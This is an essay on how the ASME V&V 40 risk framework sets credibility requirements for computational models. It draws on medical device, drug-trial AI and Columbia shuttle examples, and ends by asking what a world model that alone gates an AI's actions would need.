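# Credibility requirements for a model that alone decides when an error would be catastrophic

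## How a model's role and the cost of error set the credibility it needs

A computational model is a set of equations, solved on a computer, that predicts how some part of the world will behave. Engineers use such models to estimate whether an implant will crack, how hot a reactor core will get or how much a pump will damage blood, often because a physical test would be slow, expensive or dangerous. All models simplify, so their users have to decide how much evidence of accuracy is enough. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a method for makers of medical devices to decide this, the standard V&V 40. V&V stands for verification and validation, the two main ways of checking a model. ASME's *Modeling and Simulation* gives the central rule that a model's credibility should match how much people rely on it as evidence for a decision and what happens if that decision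 is wrong. Credibility here means trust, based on evidence, in the model's predictions for one particular use.

In everyday engineering, the rule mostly saves effort. A simulation that helps a designer choose between two prototypes needs only light checking if both will be physically tested anyway. The rule is much harder to satisfy when the model is the only evidence and a wrong answer would be catastrophic. Some AI safety researchers have proposed giving a model something close to that role. In their proposals, known as guaranteed-safe AI, a world model (a mathematical description of what would happen if an AI took a given action) would supply the grounds for permitting or blocking the AI's actions. If nothing else can stop a disastrous action, the world model falls in the highest-risk category under V&V 40, because it alone determines the decision and an error would have the worst possible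 consequences. ASME wrote V&V 40 for medical devices, so the standard doesn't directly specify what such a model would need or whether any model could meet the requirement, but its steps are general enough to apply to this extreme case.

### From a question to a grade of risk

An assessment starts with the question of interest, the specific real-world question that the model will help answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, based its guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), on the standard. The FDA's webinar of the same title (2024) gave "is the device safe" as an example of a question too broad to use. A question of about the right scope is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial load it is likely to experience.

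A simulated blood pump shows how the later steps depend on this one. Morrison, Hariharan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework*, applied the standard to a generic centrifugal pump, which drives blood with a spinning impeller. Such pumps can tear red blood cells open, an injury known as haemolysis, and the question of interest was whether the haemolysis would stay acceptable for the pump's intended use. The model first computes the flow of blood through the pump. It then converts the flow into damage with a power law of this general form:

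D = A × τᵝ × tᵅ

Here D is the damage, τ is the local shear stress on the blood and t is the time the blood spends under it. Researchers obtain the constants A, α and β by fitting the formula to experiments. Published values vary, and Goodin and Taskin (2026) note in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* that modellers typically have to calibrate the constants before their predictions match laboratory measurements.

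The next step is to define the context of use, which is the model's role in answering the question, including any other evidence people will consult alongside it. Morrison and colleagues defined two contexts of use for one model. In the first, the pump keeps a patient's blood moving during cardiopulmonary bypass, which lasts up to several hours. The simulation identifies the two combinations of flow and speed likely to damage the most blood, and the laboratory then measures flow and haemolysis at both, and at a third setting with low flow. In the second, the same pump gives a failing heart short-term support as a ventricular assist device, and the simulation must predict haemolysis at two further extreme settings for which no laboratory measurements exist.

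Model influence is how much the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence. Under the FDA's rule of thumb, a simulation may have low influence when animal data accompany it and high influence when it is the only source of information. When the pump is used for bypass, the answer relies less on the model because bench measurements cover the most important settings. For ventricular assistance, Goodin and Taskin rate the influence as high because the judgement that the pump is safe at two extreme settings rests on the simulation alone. Goodin also worked on the original study.

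Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* points out that it depends on the question and not on the model's role. An implanted pump that destroys too many blood cells may force surgeons to operate again or replace it, at significantly increased risk to the patient, so Goodin and Taskin rate the consequence high as well. Together, the two high ratings give a model risk of 5, the top grade on a scale of 1 to 5. Model risk is the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision and to harm.

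Another heart-pump study in the same chapter received a lower risk grade. Its model simulated flow through the left ventricle after surgeons implant an assist device. A wrong prediction could lead to clots or even death, so the consequence was again high. But the model's influence was low because animal tests and clinical trials would follow the simulation. This lowered the combined grade by two, to 3, even though nobody had run those tests yet.

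Bone plates for broken ribs provide examples from the middle of the map. In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) consider two uses of a simulation of how a titanium plate bends. In the first, a manufacturer wants to add screw holes to an existing plate and relies on the simulation alone, without further physical tests, to show that the plate will still perform. In the second, the manufacturer wants to sell new shapes, bent in advance to fit the ribs, and uses both the simulation and bench tests. Park and Lee rate the consequence as medium in both cases, because a plate that fails can injure the patient or require another operation. The simulation's influence is high in the first case and medium in the second. The cases fall on Goodin and Taskin's numbered map as follows.

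| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (flow in the left ventricle) | 4 | 5 (pump for ventricular assistance) |
| Medium | 2 | 3 (rib plate, new shapes) | 4 (rib plate, added holes) |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the number in each cell is the sum of its row and column minus one. Relying on the model one step less, or making the outcome one step less harmful, therefore lowers the grade by one.

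### The evidence that a grade calls for

The grade determines how thorough the checking must be. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, V&V 40 helps users decide how much rigour is necessary; other manuals cover how to do the checking. The standard divides the work into credibility factors, which are single items of evidence that assessors grade separately. Park and Lee use 23 factors, grouped under verification, validation and applicability.

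Verification checks the mathematics and the software. In code verification, modellers run the program on problems whose exact solutions they know. The strictest form, according to Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, is to refine the computational mesh step by step and check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts. Calculation verification then estimates the numerical error in the problem at hand, where no exact solution exists. For the pump in its high-risk context, Morrison and colleagues checked the damage formula against published benchmarks, studied how the results changed with finer grids, and estimated the numerical error in both velocity and haemolysis. They also discussed how hard it is to verify models of turbulence and blood damage. None of this uses observations of the real world, so it can't show whether the equations are right.

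Validation compares a model's predictions with real measurements, called the comparator. Viceconti and colleagues state plainly that without comparator data there is no validation. For the pump, experimenters measured velocities in a fluid that flows like blood, and haemolysis in pig or human blood. They ran the same haemolysis test on an assist device already approved for clinical use and took the damage it caused as the acceptable limit. They repeated the measurements five times at each setting. The modellers estimated the uncertainty in the fluid properties, flow rate and impeller speed, and ran the model many times with randomly varied inputs to see how far the predictions spread.

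A model that agrees well with its comparator may still perform badly in use, because the two situations differ. V&V 40 uses the term "applicability" for the relevance of the validation tests to the conditions of use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a hip implant. Strain gauges on a synthetic bone in a laboratory rig can validate a model of bone remodelling, but the model must then apply to real patients, whose anatomy and movement vary. Some of the quantities that matter are too deep in the body to measure. Adding detail to the model does not necessarily help, because a more complex model usually needs more parameters, some of them poorly known.

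The outcome of the pump study depended on applicability, because measurements existed for only three of the five settings in question. With uncertainties included, haemolysis was acceptable at the first measured setting, but neither the tests nor the simulation could rule out that it exceeded the threshold at the second and third. For one of the two untested settings, Morrison and colleagues concluded that the pump would not do unacceptable damage, assuming that the model's error there would resemble its error at the first setting. For the other, they judged the model not credible enough. The haemolysis figures are hypothetical, so the example demonstrates the reasoning but is not evidence about the safety of a real pump. Even after a careful assessment in the top cell, the model could not support the decision across the whole operating range. Goodin and Taskin suggest adding other evidence,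 either animal tests or a comparison with a pump already on the market, which would reduce the model's influence.

The rigour required for each factor is chosen from a gradation, an ordered list of levels from least to most thorough. For the number of test samples, the FDA's example runs from a single sample through several to a statistically relevant number, and a medium model risk can justify choosing the middle level. Slides from the committee that drafted V&V 40, ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, include a similar gradation for comparing outputs. Its levels are comparing two plots by eye, computing the differences, including the uncertainty in at least one of the outputs, and including the uncertainty in both outputs and the comparison error.

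Park and Lee's rib plate is a useful test of how this works when a decision relies on a simulation alone. They graded each factor with letters, with a as the lowest grade. For their medium-to-high risk, they aimed for b or c on factors with three levels and c or d on factors with four. Most of their grades met this target, but three fell below it. The range of characteristics among the test samples got a b out of four levels, and both the number and the range of test conditions got an a because the laboratory ran only one kind of test. It bent five flat plates with eight holes each and compared four of them with the simulation, after losing one when the specimen slipped.

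Park and Lee then set two acceptance criteria. The first limits the difference between simulation and experiment to 5 percent where the simulation is the only evidence and to 10 percent where bench tests accompany it. All five outputs met the stricter limit, with differences between 2.2 and 4.7 percent. The second criterion requires |E|/U to be no greater than 1, where E is the difference and U is the combined uncertainty of the simulation and the experiment at 95 percent confidence. Bending stiffness, structural stiffness and yield force passed. The ratio was 1.18 for bending strength and 2.25 for the force at 10 millimetres of displacement, so for those two outputs the difference is larger than the known uncertainties can explain. Park and Lee still accepted the model because the errors stayed below 5 percent.

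The 5 percent result has another weakness, which is that Park and Lee set the friction between plate and rollers at 0.1 because that value brought the simulation closest to the experiment. With 0.05 the force at 10 millimetres would have been off by 9 percent, and with 0.2 the yield force would have been off by 7 percent. The FDA distinguishes calibration, where modellers tune parameters to fit data, from validation, which needs data independent of those that went into the model. Park and Lee used the same bending tests partly for both. The model then predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2 percent. That is far smaller than the model's own error, so the prediction is only useful if the error is nearly the same for both designs, and nobody tested a plate with more holes to check. Park and Lee acknowledge that physical tests of the extended plates would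 add complementary evidence. A regulator might reasonably accept these weaknesses for a medium consequence, but one would want much stronger evidence in the cell above.

A limit of 5 percent also has no fixed relation to harm. An error of that size hardly matters if a part will break at twice its expected load, but it could be fatal if the part will break at 3 percent above that load. FDA's *A “Threshold based” Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2025) therefore compares the error with the safety margin. The error is the difference between simulation and experiment, and the margin is the distance between the simulation and the level at which harm begins. The model passes if the error is smaller than the margin and their confidence intervals do not overlap. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* (2017) applied the idea to shear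 stress in a nozzle, where harm begins at the stress that damages red blood cells. This is the most rational of the criteria above, because it requires more accuracy as the margin gets thinner. It needs a known threshold for harm and measurements from the condition in question, and the measurements were missing at the pump's two untested settings.

Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer must argue twice that the evidence for a model is adequate. Before the work begins, it argues that the planned checks would be sufficient for the context of use and its risk, and it can ask the agency to comment on the plan. Afterwards, it argues that the actual results are sufficient, which it may do even if some goals were missed, provided it can give a rationale. If the plan is unachievable from the start, according to the drafting committee's slides, one "might need to redefine the context of use",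 which changes the risk and lowers the credibility required. In practice, this means bringing in other evidence or giving the model a smaller role. That option isn't available when the context of use is defined by having no evidence other than the model.

### Where the scale stops

V&V 40 gives no way to estimate how often a model will be wrong, even if the model reaches the top level on every factor. The levels are ordered, so a c implies more thorough work than a b, but V&V 40 doesn't assign a probability of failure to any level or quantify the difference between levels. Park and Lee tightened the permitted error from 10 percent to 5 between their two contexts, which presumably makes a wrong decision less likely, but the method provides no way to tell whether the probability falls by half or by a factor of a hundred.

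The consequence axis also has an upper limit. In the FDA's description, it extends from minor inconvenience for the patient to serious injury or death. A defective implant that kills one person belongs in the top row, and so would a failure that killed a hundred thousand people. Both would get a grade of 5 and require the same gradations. This is sensible for medical devices, whose failures harm patients one at a time. But when a model's errors could be catastrophic for a whole society, the scale stops distinguishing between outcomes at about the severity where the differences begin to matter.

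The FDA's device guidance doesn't fill this gap either, because it sets no particular level of credibility for any type of submission. The FDA decides that case by case, probably in discussion with the office that reviews the device, and manufacturers may define their own credibility factors and gradations. The guidance also covers only models based on physical or biological principles, and the parts of hybrid models that are. It excludes pure machine learning, and that alone would exclude a world model that an AI system had learned from data. The agency addresses AI models in a separate draft guidance.

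Barna Szabó, an engineer known for his work on the mathematics of finite-element analysis, has raised a more basic objection. He argues that such standards assess how people built and checked a model, while an engineer who has to sign off a design needs to know how reliable the model's predictions are. The rib-plate study lends him some support. Documented software procedures and peer review of the inputs each earned a c, and both grades describe what people did. A team could do all of this conscientiously and still have a model that is wrong in a way none of the checks would reveal.

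V&V 40 does consider accuracy, so the objection goes a little too far if it means that the standard ignores it. One of the 23 factors grades how well the model's outputs agree with the test results, and the 5 percent limit is a claim about predictions. But agreement on four plates in one test rig is limited evidence of the model's reliability, and the other factors are there to persuade a reader that the agreement will hold outside the test. Defenders of the standard reply instead that it was never meant to measure reliability, only to organise the evidence so that people who know the case can judge whether it is sufficient. The FDA says the final decision requires "clinical and engineering judgment". The nozzle study concedes that the decision is "often subjective", even after a rigorous account of the uncertainties, and calls for objective mechanisms that take model risk into account.

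The reply seems adequate for medical devices. Reviewers see many similar products, and when they misjudge one, they eventually learn of the mistake from injured patients and returned devices and correct their judgement. Nobody can calibrate judgement this way on a catastrophe that must not happen even once, so the lack of a number is a serious gap in the highest-risk cell, although it is tolerable in device regulation.

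### Reading model risk as an expected loss

One way to supply the missing number is to treat model risk as an expected loss:

expected loss = p × q × L

In this formula, p is the probability that the model approves an action that would cause the harm, q is the probability that nothing else then stops the harm, and L is the size of the loss. V&V 40 contains no such equation, but its two axes correspond fairly well to q and L, and credibility corresponds to confidence that p is small.

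The middle factor needs some care. Two sorts of things can stop the harm. Other evidence may contradict the model before anyone acts on it, as an animal test might for the pump, and an independent barrier may limit the damage afterwards, as a surgeon can by removing a pump that destroys blood. Model influence covers only the other evidence. When influence is total, no other evidence exists, so nothing can overturn a wrong approval before the decision. If the model's approval is also the last safeguard, with no barrier behind it, then q equals 1 and the expected loss is simply p × L. All the protection has to come from the model being right. (The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider the probability of harm as well as its severity when they rate the consequence, so a barrier could earn some credit there. That is easy to miss if one reads the map as a table of worst outcomes.)

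A hypothetical case shows how much q matters. People will tolerate an expected loss of one life per million decisions, and a wrong approval kills one patient unless something intervenes. If q is 1, the model may wrongly approve no more than once in a million decisions. A bench test that catches 99 of every 100 wrong approvals lowers q to 0.01, so the model may wrongly approve once in ten thousand decisions. If there is no bench test and a wrong approval would kill a million people, p must not exceed one in a trillion at the same tolerance.

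A second safeguard helps that much only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the model, since q is the chance that the safeguard fails when the model is already wrong. In the pump study, for example, the simulation and the bench test both used the damage caused by an approved device as the threshold for the new pump. If that threshold were too lenient for the patients in question, the pump would pass both, and q would be close to 1 for that mistake, however good the measurements.

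The additive map also makes more sense on this reading. Adding ranks is equivalent to multiplying quantities if each step up either axis represents the same factor, such as ten. The grade would then track the logarithm of q × L, and a higher grade would require a proportionally smaller p. But V&V 40 does not assign factors to its steps, and no fixed factor could apply to the top row because it has no upper limit.

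NATO's method for assessing the risk of using a model is similar. It treats use risk as the probability that relying on a model's results leads to an unacceptable outcome, taken together with the impact of that outcome. That probability corresponds to p × q in the notation above. A military planner with several sources of information may find the combined figure more convenient because it gives the probability of a bad result directly. Keeping p and q separate helps when somebody proposes to drop the other sources. A combined probability of one in a million could come from an excellent model with no other safeguard, or from a mediocre model with a strong independent check. In the second case, removing the check would greatly increase the risk. When the model has total influence and there is no barrier, q is 1 and the two formulas coincide.

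Both formulas describe a single decision. A pump manufacturer uses its model to answer a few questions about each product, whereas a world model used to approve an AI's actions would have to be run continually. If the chance of wrongly approving a catastrophic action were one in a million for each action, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such approval over a million actions would be about 63 percent.

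## Medical decisions that rest on a model alone

In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulation of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials of automatic insulin systems, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. A developer could test a dosing algorithm on virtual patients and then go straight to proposing a trial in people. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on drugs, describes a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which an AI model alone decides whether a drug trial participant stays in hospital after a dose or goes home. A wrong decision could be fatal.

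### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it as a drug. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can push it low enough to cause seizures, coma or death. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. A bad algorithm could therefore give the wearer an overdose without anyone having checked the dose.

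The simulator comes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, and researchers call it UVA/Padova. It joins models of the stomach, the gut and the movement of glucose around the body to a model of insulin. In outline, the equations balance what enters the blood against what leaves it:

change in blood glucose = absorption from the gut + release by the liver − uptake by tissues − loss in urine

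Insulin makes the liver release less glucose and tissues take up more. The simulator also includes the errors of the glucose sensor and the pump, so the algorithm has to work with imperfect readings and doses, as it would in a real device.

There are 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of values for the model's parameters. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials* explains that the developers drew these sets from a joint distribution, varying the parameters together instead of one at a time. They wanted the virtual patients to differ as much as real ones in traits such as weight, daily insulin dose and the insulin needed for a given meal. A developer can connect any sensor, pump and algorithm to this population. According to *Diabetes Technology*, simulating 24 hours of automatic control takes less than two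 seconds.

The evidence for the simulator was that its output agreed with measurements in people. This evidence, which was mainly about a population, supports the claim that the virtual patients cover the range of real ones, which a developer needs to stress-test an algorithm. It doesn't show that the model can predict a particular person's glucose on a particular day.

The 2008 and 2013 versions also had a serious gap. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast and dinner had the same glucose curve both times. Real patients respond differently because their insulin sensitivity changes over the day and their glucose often rises in the early morning (the dawn phenomenon). The 2017 version added both effects. Its developers calibrated it with a test meal containing three tracers, which distinguished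 glucose from the meal from glucose made by the body. Its daily curves came close to readings from patients' sensors. Some researchers kept using a commercial version with 33 virtual patients and constant insulin sensitivity. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* acknowledges that assuming constant sensitivity limits what simulations of several meals can show.

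Such a gap also limits what a developer can infer from the number of virtual patients. Suppose an algorithm keeps all 300 of them within safe limits. If they are a fair sample of real patients, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it would fail in fewer than about 1 percent of people. Simulating 300,000 patients would take little computing time and would reduce that calculated figure a thousandfold. But if the equations leave out the dawn phenomenon, none of the 300,000 will have it, and the real failure rate could be as high as before.

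### What a favourable result permitted

A favourable result in the simulator replaced only animal testing. The device still had to go through trials in people before anyone could sell it. *Diabetes Technology* states that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee the same in patients. It limits the simulator's purpose to testing extreme situations and the algorithm's stability, and to ruling out inefficient approaches.

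The model's influence therefore depends on the question. The simulation had close to total influence on whether an algorithm was safe enough to try on volunteers, because it was the only preclinical test of what the algorithm would do to a patient's glucose. It had much less influence on whether the finished device was safe to sell, since clinical trials would follow. The flow model of the left ventricle got its low influence rating for the same reason. Nobody could have graded the simulator under V&V 40 at the time, because ASME published the standard ten years later.

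The FDA could tolerate total influence at the first of these decisions, plausibly because it led only to a supervised trial. Staff can measure a volunteer's blood glucose directly, stop the pump and give sugar if the level falls too far. So q in the expected-loss formula, the chance that nothing else stops the harm, was well below 1. The safeguard was also independent of the simulator, because a measurement of real blood doesn't inherit the simulator's mistakes. If the algorithm failed at dawn because no virtual patient had a dawn phenomenon, the staff would see the problem in the glucose readings.

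The missing daily rhythm is decent evidence for this reading. An error that affects every virtual patient every night would be hard to excuse in a model that decided whether a device could go on sale, but it is much easier to accept if the next stage of testing is likely to expose it.

A competing explanation is that the FDA accepted the simulator because it was at least as informative as the animal trials it replaced. A healthy dog or pig is also a model of a human patient, and no animal study covers the differences among 100 children with diabetes. This explanation is probably partly true, but it doesn't remove the need for supervision. If animal trials had been the last step before sale, a simulator that only matched them would have given patients very little protection. Animal trials could be a weak test only because human trials came next, as they also did after the simulator.

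The FDA later accepted the simulator for more than dosing algorithms. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists artificial pancreases, new forms of insulin and glucose sensors among the treatments for which the FDA accepts it in place of preclinical trials. Each extension is a new context of use and needs its own evidence. To compare the long-acting insulins glargine and degludec, for instance, the researchers had to add a model of how degludec enters the blood, using data from patients who had taken repeated doses.

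Developers of other patient models have often skipped this work. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, a paper by FDA researchers, reviews simulations used to test automatic control of blood pressure and fluids. Many groups had adapted an existing model but rarely checked whether the modified version was still valid for its new purpose. The paper also reports that developers of physiological models regularly present a good fit to the calibration data as evidence of credibility, although that fit shows only that the tuning worked.

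### An AI model that sends participants home

In the FDA's hypothetical case, an experimental medicine called Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital after a dose. The data showed that some of them were at low risk, so the sponsor (the company running the trial) wants to use an AI model to identify such people in the next study, send them home and monitor them as outpatients.

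The FDA takes a sponsor through seven steps, the first three largely from V&V 40. The sponsor first defines the question of interest, which here is which participants can safely do without a hospital stay. It then defines the context of use, in which the model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and no other evidence enters the decision. In step 3 the sponsor assesses model risk. The FDA rates influence as high because the model alone determines where a participant is monitored, and consequence as high because someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction where they may not receive proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

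In a second example, an AI system in a factory inspects images of every vial of an injectable medicine, Drug B, to check that it contains the right volume. The consequence of an error is again high, because the wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch before releasing it, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. Because the sample doesn't cover every vial, a single bad one could get past both checks, though a fault that affected a whole batch probably would not.

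In step 4, the sponsor plans how to establish the model's credibility. The FDA lists what the plan may need to cover, and for a high-risk model it may ask for everything on the list and more. The list includes the model's inputs, architecture and parameters, why the sponsor chose that type of model, where the training data came from and how people labelled them, and how the sponsor guarded against overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The test data must be independent of the development data, and could come from a different clinical trial or health system, for example. The sponsor should also show that the test data resemble the conditions of use, give confidence intervals for every performance measure, estimate the uncertainty of individual predictions and describe the model's known limitations and biases.

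In step 5 the sponsor carries out the plan, and in step 6 it reports the results and any deviations. Step 7 is to judge whether the model is adequate. The FDA ends its two examples at step 3 because, it says, the right evidence depends on details of a development programme that a hypothetical case can't capture. It says high-risk models should meet more stringent performance criteria, but gives no figure. So the FDA has placed a model in the high-high cell without saying what evidence would be enough, or whether any would.

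Rough arithmetic shows how demanding a numerical requirement could be. Suppose 2 percent of participants have the reaction, and the sponsor wants to claim with 95 percent confidence that the model catches at least 99 percent of them. The model would have to identify 299 out of 299 reactions in an independent test. That would take data on about 15,000 participants, far more than most drug trials enrol. Even then, a new study of 1,000 people would have 20 reactions on average, and in roughly one such study in five, a model that caught exactly 99 percent would send home someone who later reacted. The sponsor could set a more cautious threshold for calling someone low-risk, but then more people would stay in hospital and the model would be less useful.

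Applicability is also a problem. The earlier participants all stayed in hospital, so the sponsor knows who had the reaction, which makes the data unusually good for testing the model's predictions. But the sponsor has no data on how quickly a reaction would be noticed at home or how often help would arrive in time, so even an excellent test of the model would leave the severity of its errors largely unknown.

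A model can also become less credible after it has been assessed. The FDA warns that an AI model may perform worse when new inputs differ from its training data. It asks for continued monitoring while a model remains in use, and for retraining and retesting if necessary. The FDA discusses this problem mainly in manufacturing, but a trial that recruits at new hospitals could also face it.

### When credibility falls short

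The FDA lists five possible outcomes when either the agency or the sponsor finds the evidence insufficient. It doesn't apply them to the hospital example, so the last column of this table is only a sketch of how they might work there.

| Option | Effect | Possible use in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Add other types of evidence | Lowers the model's influence | A blood test after dosing must confirm that the participant is at low risk |
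| Establish controls to mitigate the risk | Adds a safeguard but can leave influence unchanged | Participants wear an alarm and stay close to the hospital |
| Make the checks more rigorous or add development data | Calls for more evidence | The sponsor tests the model on participants from another trial |
| Change the modelling approach | Replaces the model, so the sponsor needs new evidence | The sponsor tries a simpler model that doctors can inspect |
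| Reject or revise the context of use | Ends the proposed use or changes the decision | Everyone stays for 24 hours |

More rigorous checks and a new type of model reduce p, the chance of a wrong approval, or give better evidence that it is small. The decision still rests on the model alone, though, and the sponsor's evidence may still not be enough. Other evidence and extra controls reduce q instead. Rejecting the context of use is the only option certain to work, because it removes the model from the decision.

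Adding a human reviewer would reduce the model's influence on the decision less than it might appear to, because a doctor who looks at the same laboratory values and sees the model's answer first may simply agree with it. When a person is involved, the FDA asks sponsors to evaluate how the human and the model perform as a team. This is a sensible precaution, since a reviewer who never disagrees with the model doesn't make the decision safer.

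### How other evidence lowers the grade

Researchers who simulated mechanical ventilation planned from the start to use other evidence in this way. In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) assessed a model of a patient connected to a ventilator. Developers could use it to test software that gradually reduces breathing support (weaning). Hennigs and colleagues propose using the model to replace animal testing and cite the UVA/Padova simulator as a precedent. They nevertheless rate the model's influence as medium, because the decision about the software would also depend on bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data. They rate the consequence of a wrong decision as low and the overall model risk as medium-low.

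The influence rating seems reasonable, provided that somebody does the other studies. The consequence rating is harder to defend. Hennigs and colleagues justify it by pointing to ventilator alarms, supervision by clinicians and the later stages of validation. But they had already used the later stages to lower the influence rating, so they count them twice. The consequence rating is also supposed to depend only on the question. A weaning system that withdraws support too early could seriously harm a patient, and with a high consequence and the same medium influence, the model would get a 4 on Goodin and Taskin's map instead of a 2. Hennigs and colleagues could reply that their question concerns only preclinical testing, where no patient is connected to the machine. That would be a fair answer for early design work, but less so if the simulation also helps to decide whether the software is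 safe for patients, which is how they describe its influence.

The lower grade affects how much evidence looks sufficient. A prediction passes if it falls within a 90 percent confidence interval or differs from the comparison data by no more than 10 percent on average. Where neither criterion applies, a well-reasoned justification is enough. Much of the comparison uses published data. The clinical test of individual predictions used recordings from four patients. For each patient, the researchers fitted the model to one stretch of data, fixed the parameters and then predicted a later stretch. This properly separates calibration from validation, though in a very small group. The researchers had not finished verifying their code, so they describe all their results as conditional on the software being correct and say the verification must be completed before any regulatory submission.

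These gaps may be acceptable in a model that will undergo several further tests. If the developer cancelled those tests, the model would have high influence on the decision, and evidence from four patients would seem far too little.

A sponsor can also choose how much influence to give a model. Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, applied the FDA's seven steps to AI predictions that allow a clinical trial to enrol fewer people. They rate influence from low to high, depending on how far the sponsor cuts enrolment. They add that the sponsor can check the predictions partway through the trial, without seeing which treatment seems to be working, and recruit more people if the model has performed worse than expected. Fakhouri was a contact for the draft guidance at the FDA before she moved to the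 research company Parexel, so this is an informed use of the method. But the consequence in this case is low, because an error mostly reduces the sponsor's chance of detecting that its drug works, so the paper offers little help with a model whose errors could kill.

### The status of the rules

The FDA's web page marks the guidance as a draft and not for implementation, and the US health department's guidance portal still listed it as a draft in July 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early October. The timing is hard to predict because the FDA has lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The acting commissioner says that AI remains a top priority. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, which sponsors could depart from if they had another way to meet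 the law.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common technical rules, adopted its guideline M15 on 29 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026). M15 covers the use of models in drug development, expressly including AI. It sets expectations for verification and validation and requires developers to describe the limitations of their training data. The 2024 consultation draft graded model risk on the same two axes as V&V 40.

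### Harm to one patient at a time

In both the simulator case and the hospital case, an error harms individual patients. If a volunteer's glucose falls dangerously low, or a participant has the reaction at home, the sponsor can halt the trial and find out what went wrong. Someone may die, but the harm is limited to the people exposed before the trial is stopped. The failure also provides evidence about the model that earlier tests had not.

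The FDA may soon rely on this kind of learning more openly. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper from the agency on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes grading these devices by how independently they act, up to taking clinical action by themselves, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. No one can test every possible input to such a device, so the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Regulators can make that exchange only if the first failures are small enough for them to correct the device before it does much more harm.

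## The foam-strike model used for the shuttle Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts aboard. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers estimated the damage with a formula called Crater, which nobody had tested on debris close to that size. They concluded that the crew could return safely. If they were wrong, the shuttle couldn't turn back once it had begun re-entry. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge, and the shuttle broke up, killing everyone aboard.

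### What Crater computed

CAIB, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, traced the formula to 1966, when Apollo engineers wanted to estimate the craters that micrometeoroids would make. Between 1979 and 1985 engineers adapted it to the tiles that protected the shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry. It predicts how far a projectile will penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρf^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρt^(1/6))

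Here p is the depth of the hole, L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, and ρf is its density. V is the part of its speed directed straight into the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρt are the strength and density of the tile. The number 0.0195 is an empirical constant, so the formula partly summarizes past tests.

Before Columbia's last flight, engineers normally used the Crater model to check whether small pieces of debris, usually ice from the tank, would threaten the tiles during launch. They had calibrated it with ice in 1978 and with foam in 1979 and 1999. The projectiles were no larger than 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres) and hit single tiles, whereas the tiles on a shuttle sit in groups. Nobody tested larger projectiles because nobody believed larger debris could hit the shuttle.

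Analysts at Boeing estimated from film of the launch that the foam was travelling at about 750 feet per second and struck at an angle of less than 20 degrees. They made two estimates of its size. The larger, 20 by 16 by 6 inches, is 640 times the volume of the largest test projectile. CAIB's best estimate of the foam's volume was 400 times that of the projectile.

| | Calibration tests | Columbia analysis |
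|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Cylinder used to represent the debris | Up to 3/8 inch across and 3 inches long | 6 inches across and 20 inches long |
| Tile material | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200, a denser type |

For the same foam, speed and tile, Crater's formula predicts a hole about 11 times as deep for the Columbia cylinder as for the largest test cylinder. But the exponents that produce this ratio had been checked only on small projectiles. CAIB describes Crater's precision outside its validated limits as unknown.

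Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The analysts discounted this result for two reasons. Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in the tests, so engineers regarded it as "conservative". It also did not account for the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the material above.

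The second reason is a physical argument and might have been sound. The first is weaker, because Crater was known to be "conservative", meaning that it overestimated damage, only for small projectiles. The analysts had no test that could show whether it would also overestimate the damage from an object 400 times larger. They were right to doubt Crater's estimate, but they should have considered that it could be too low as well as too high.

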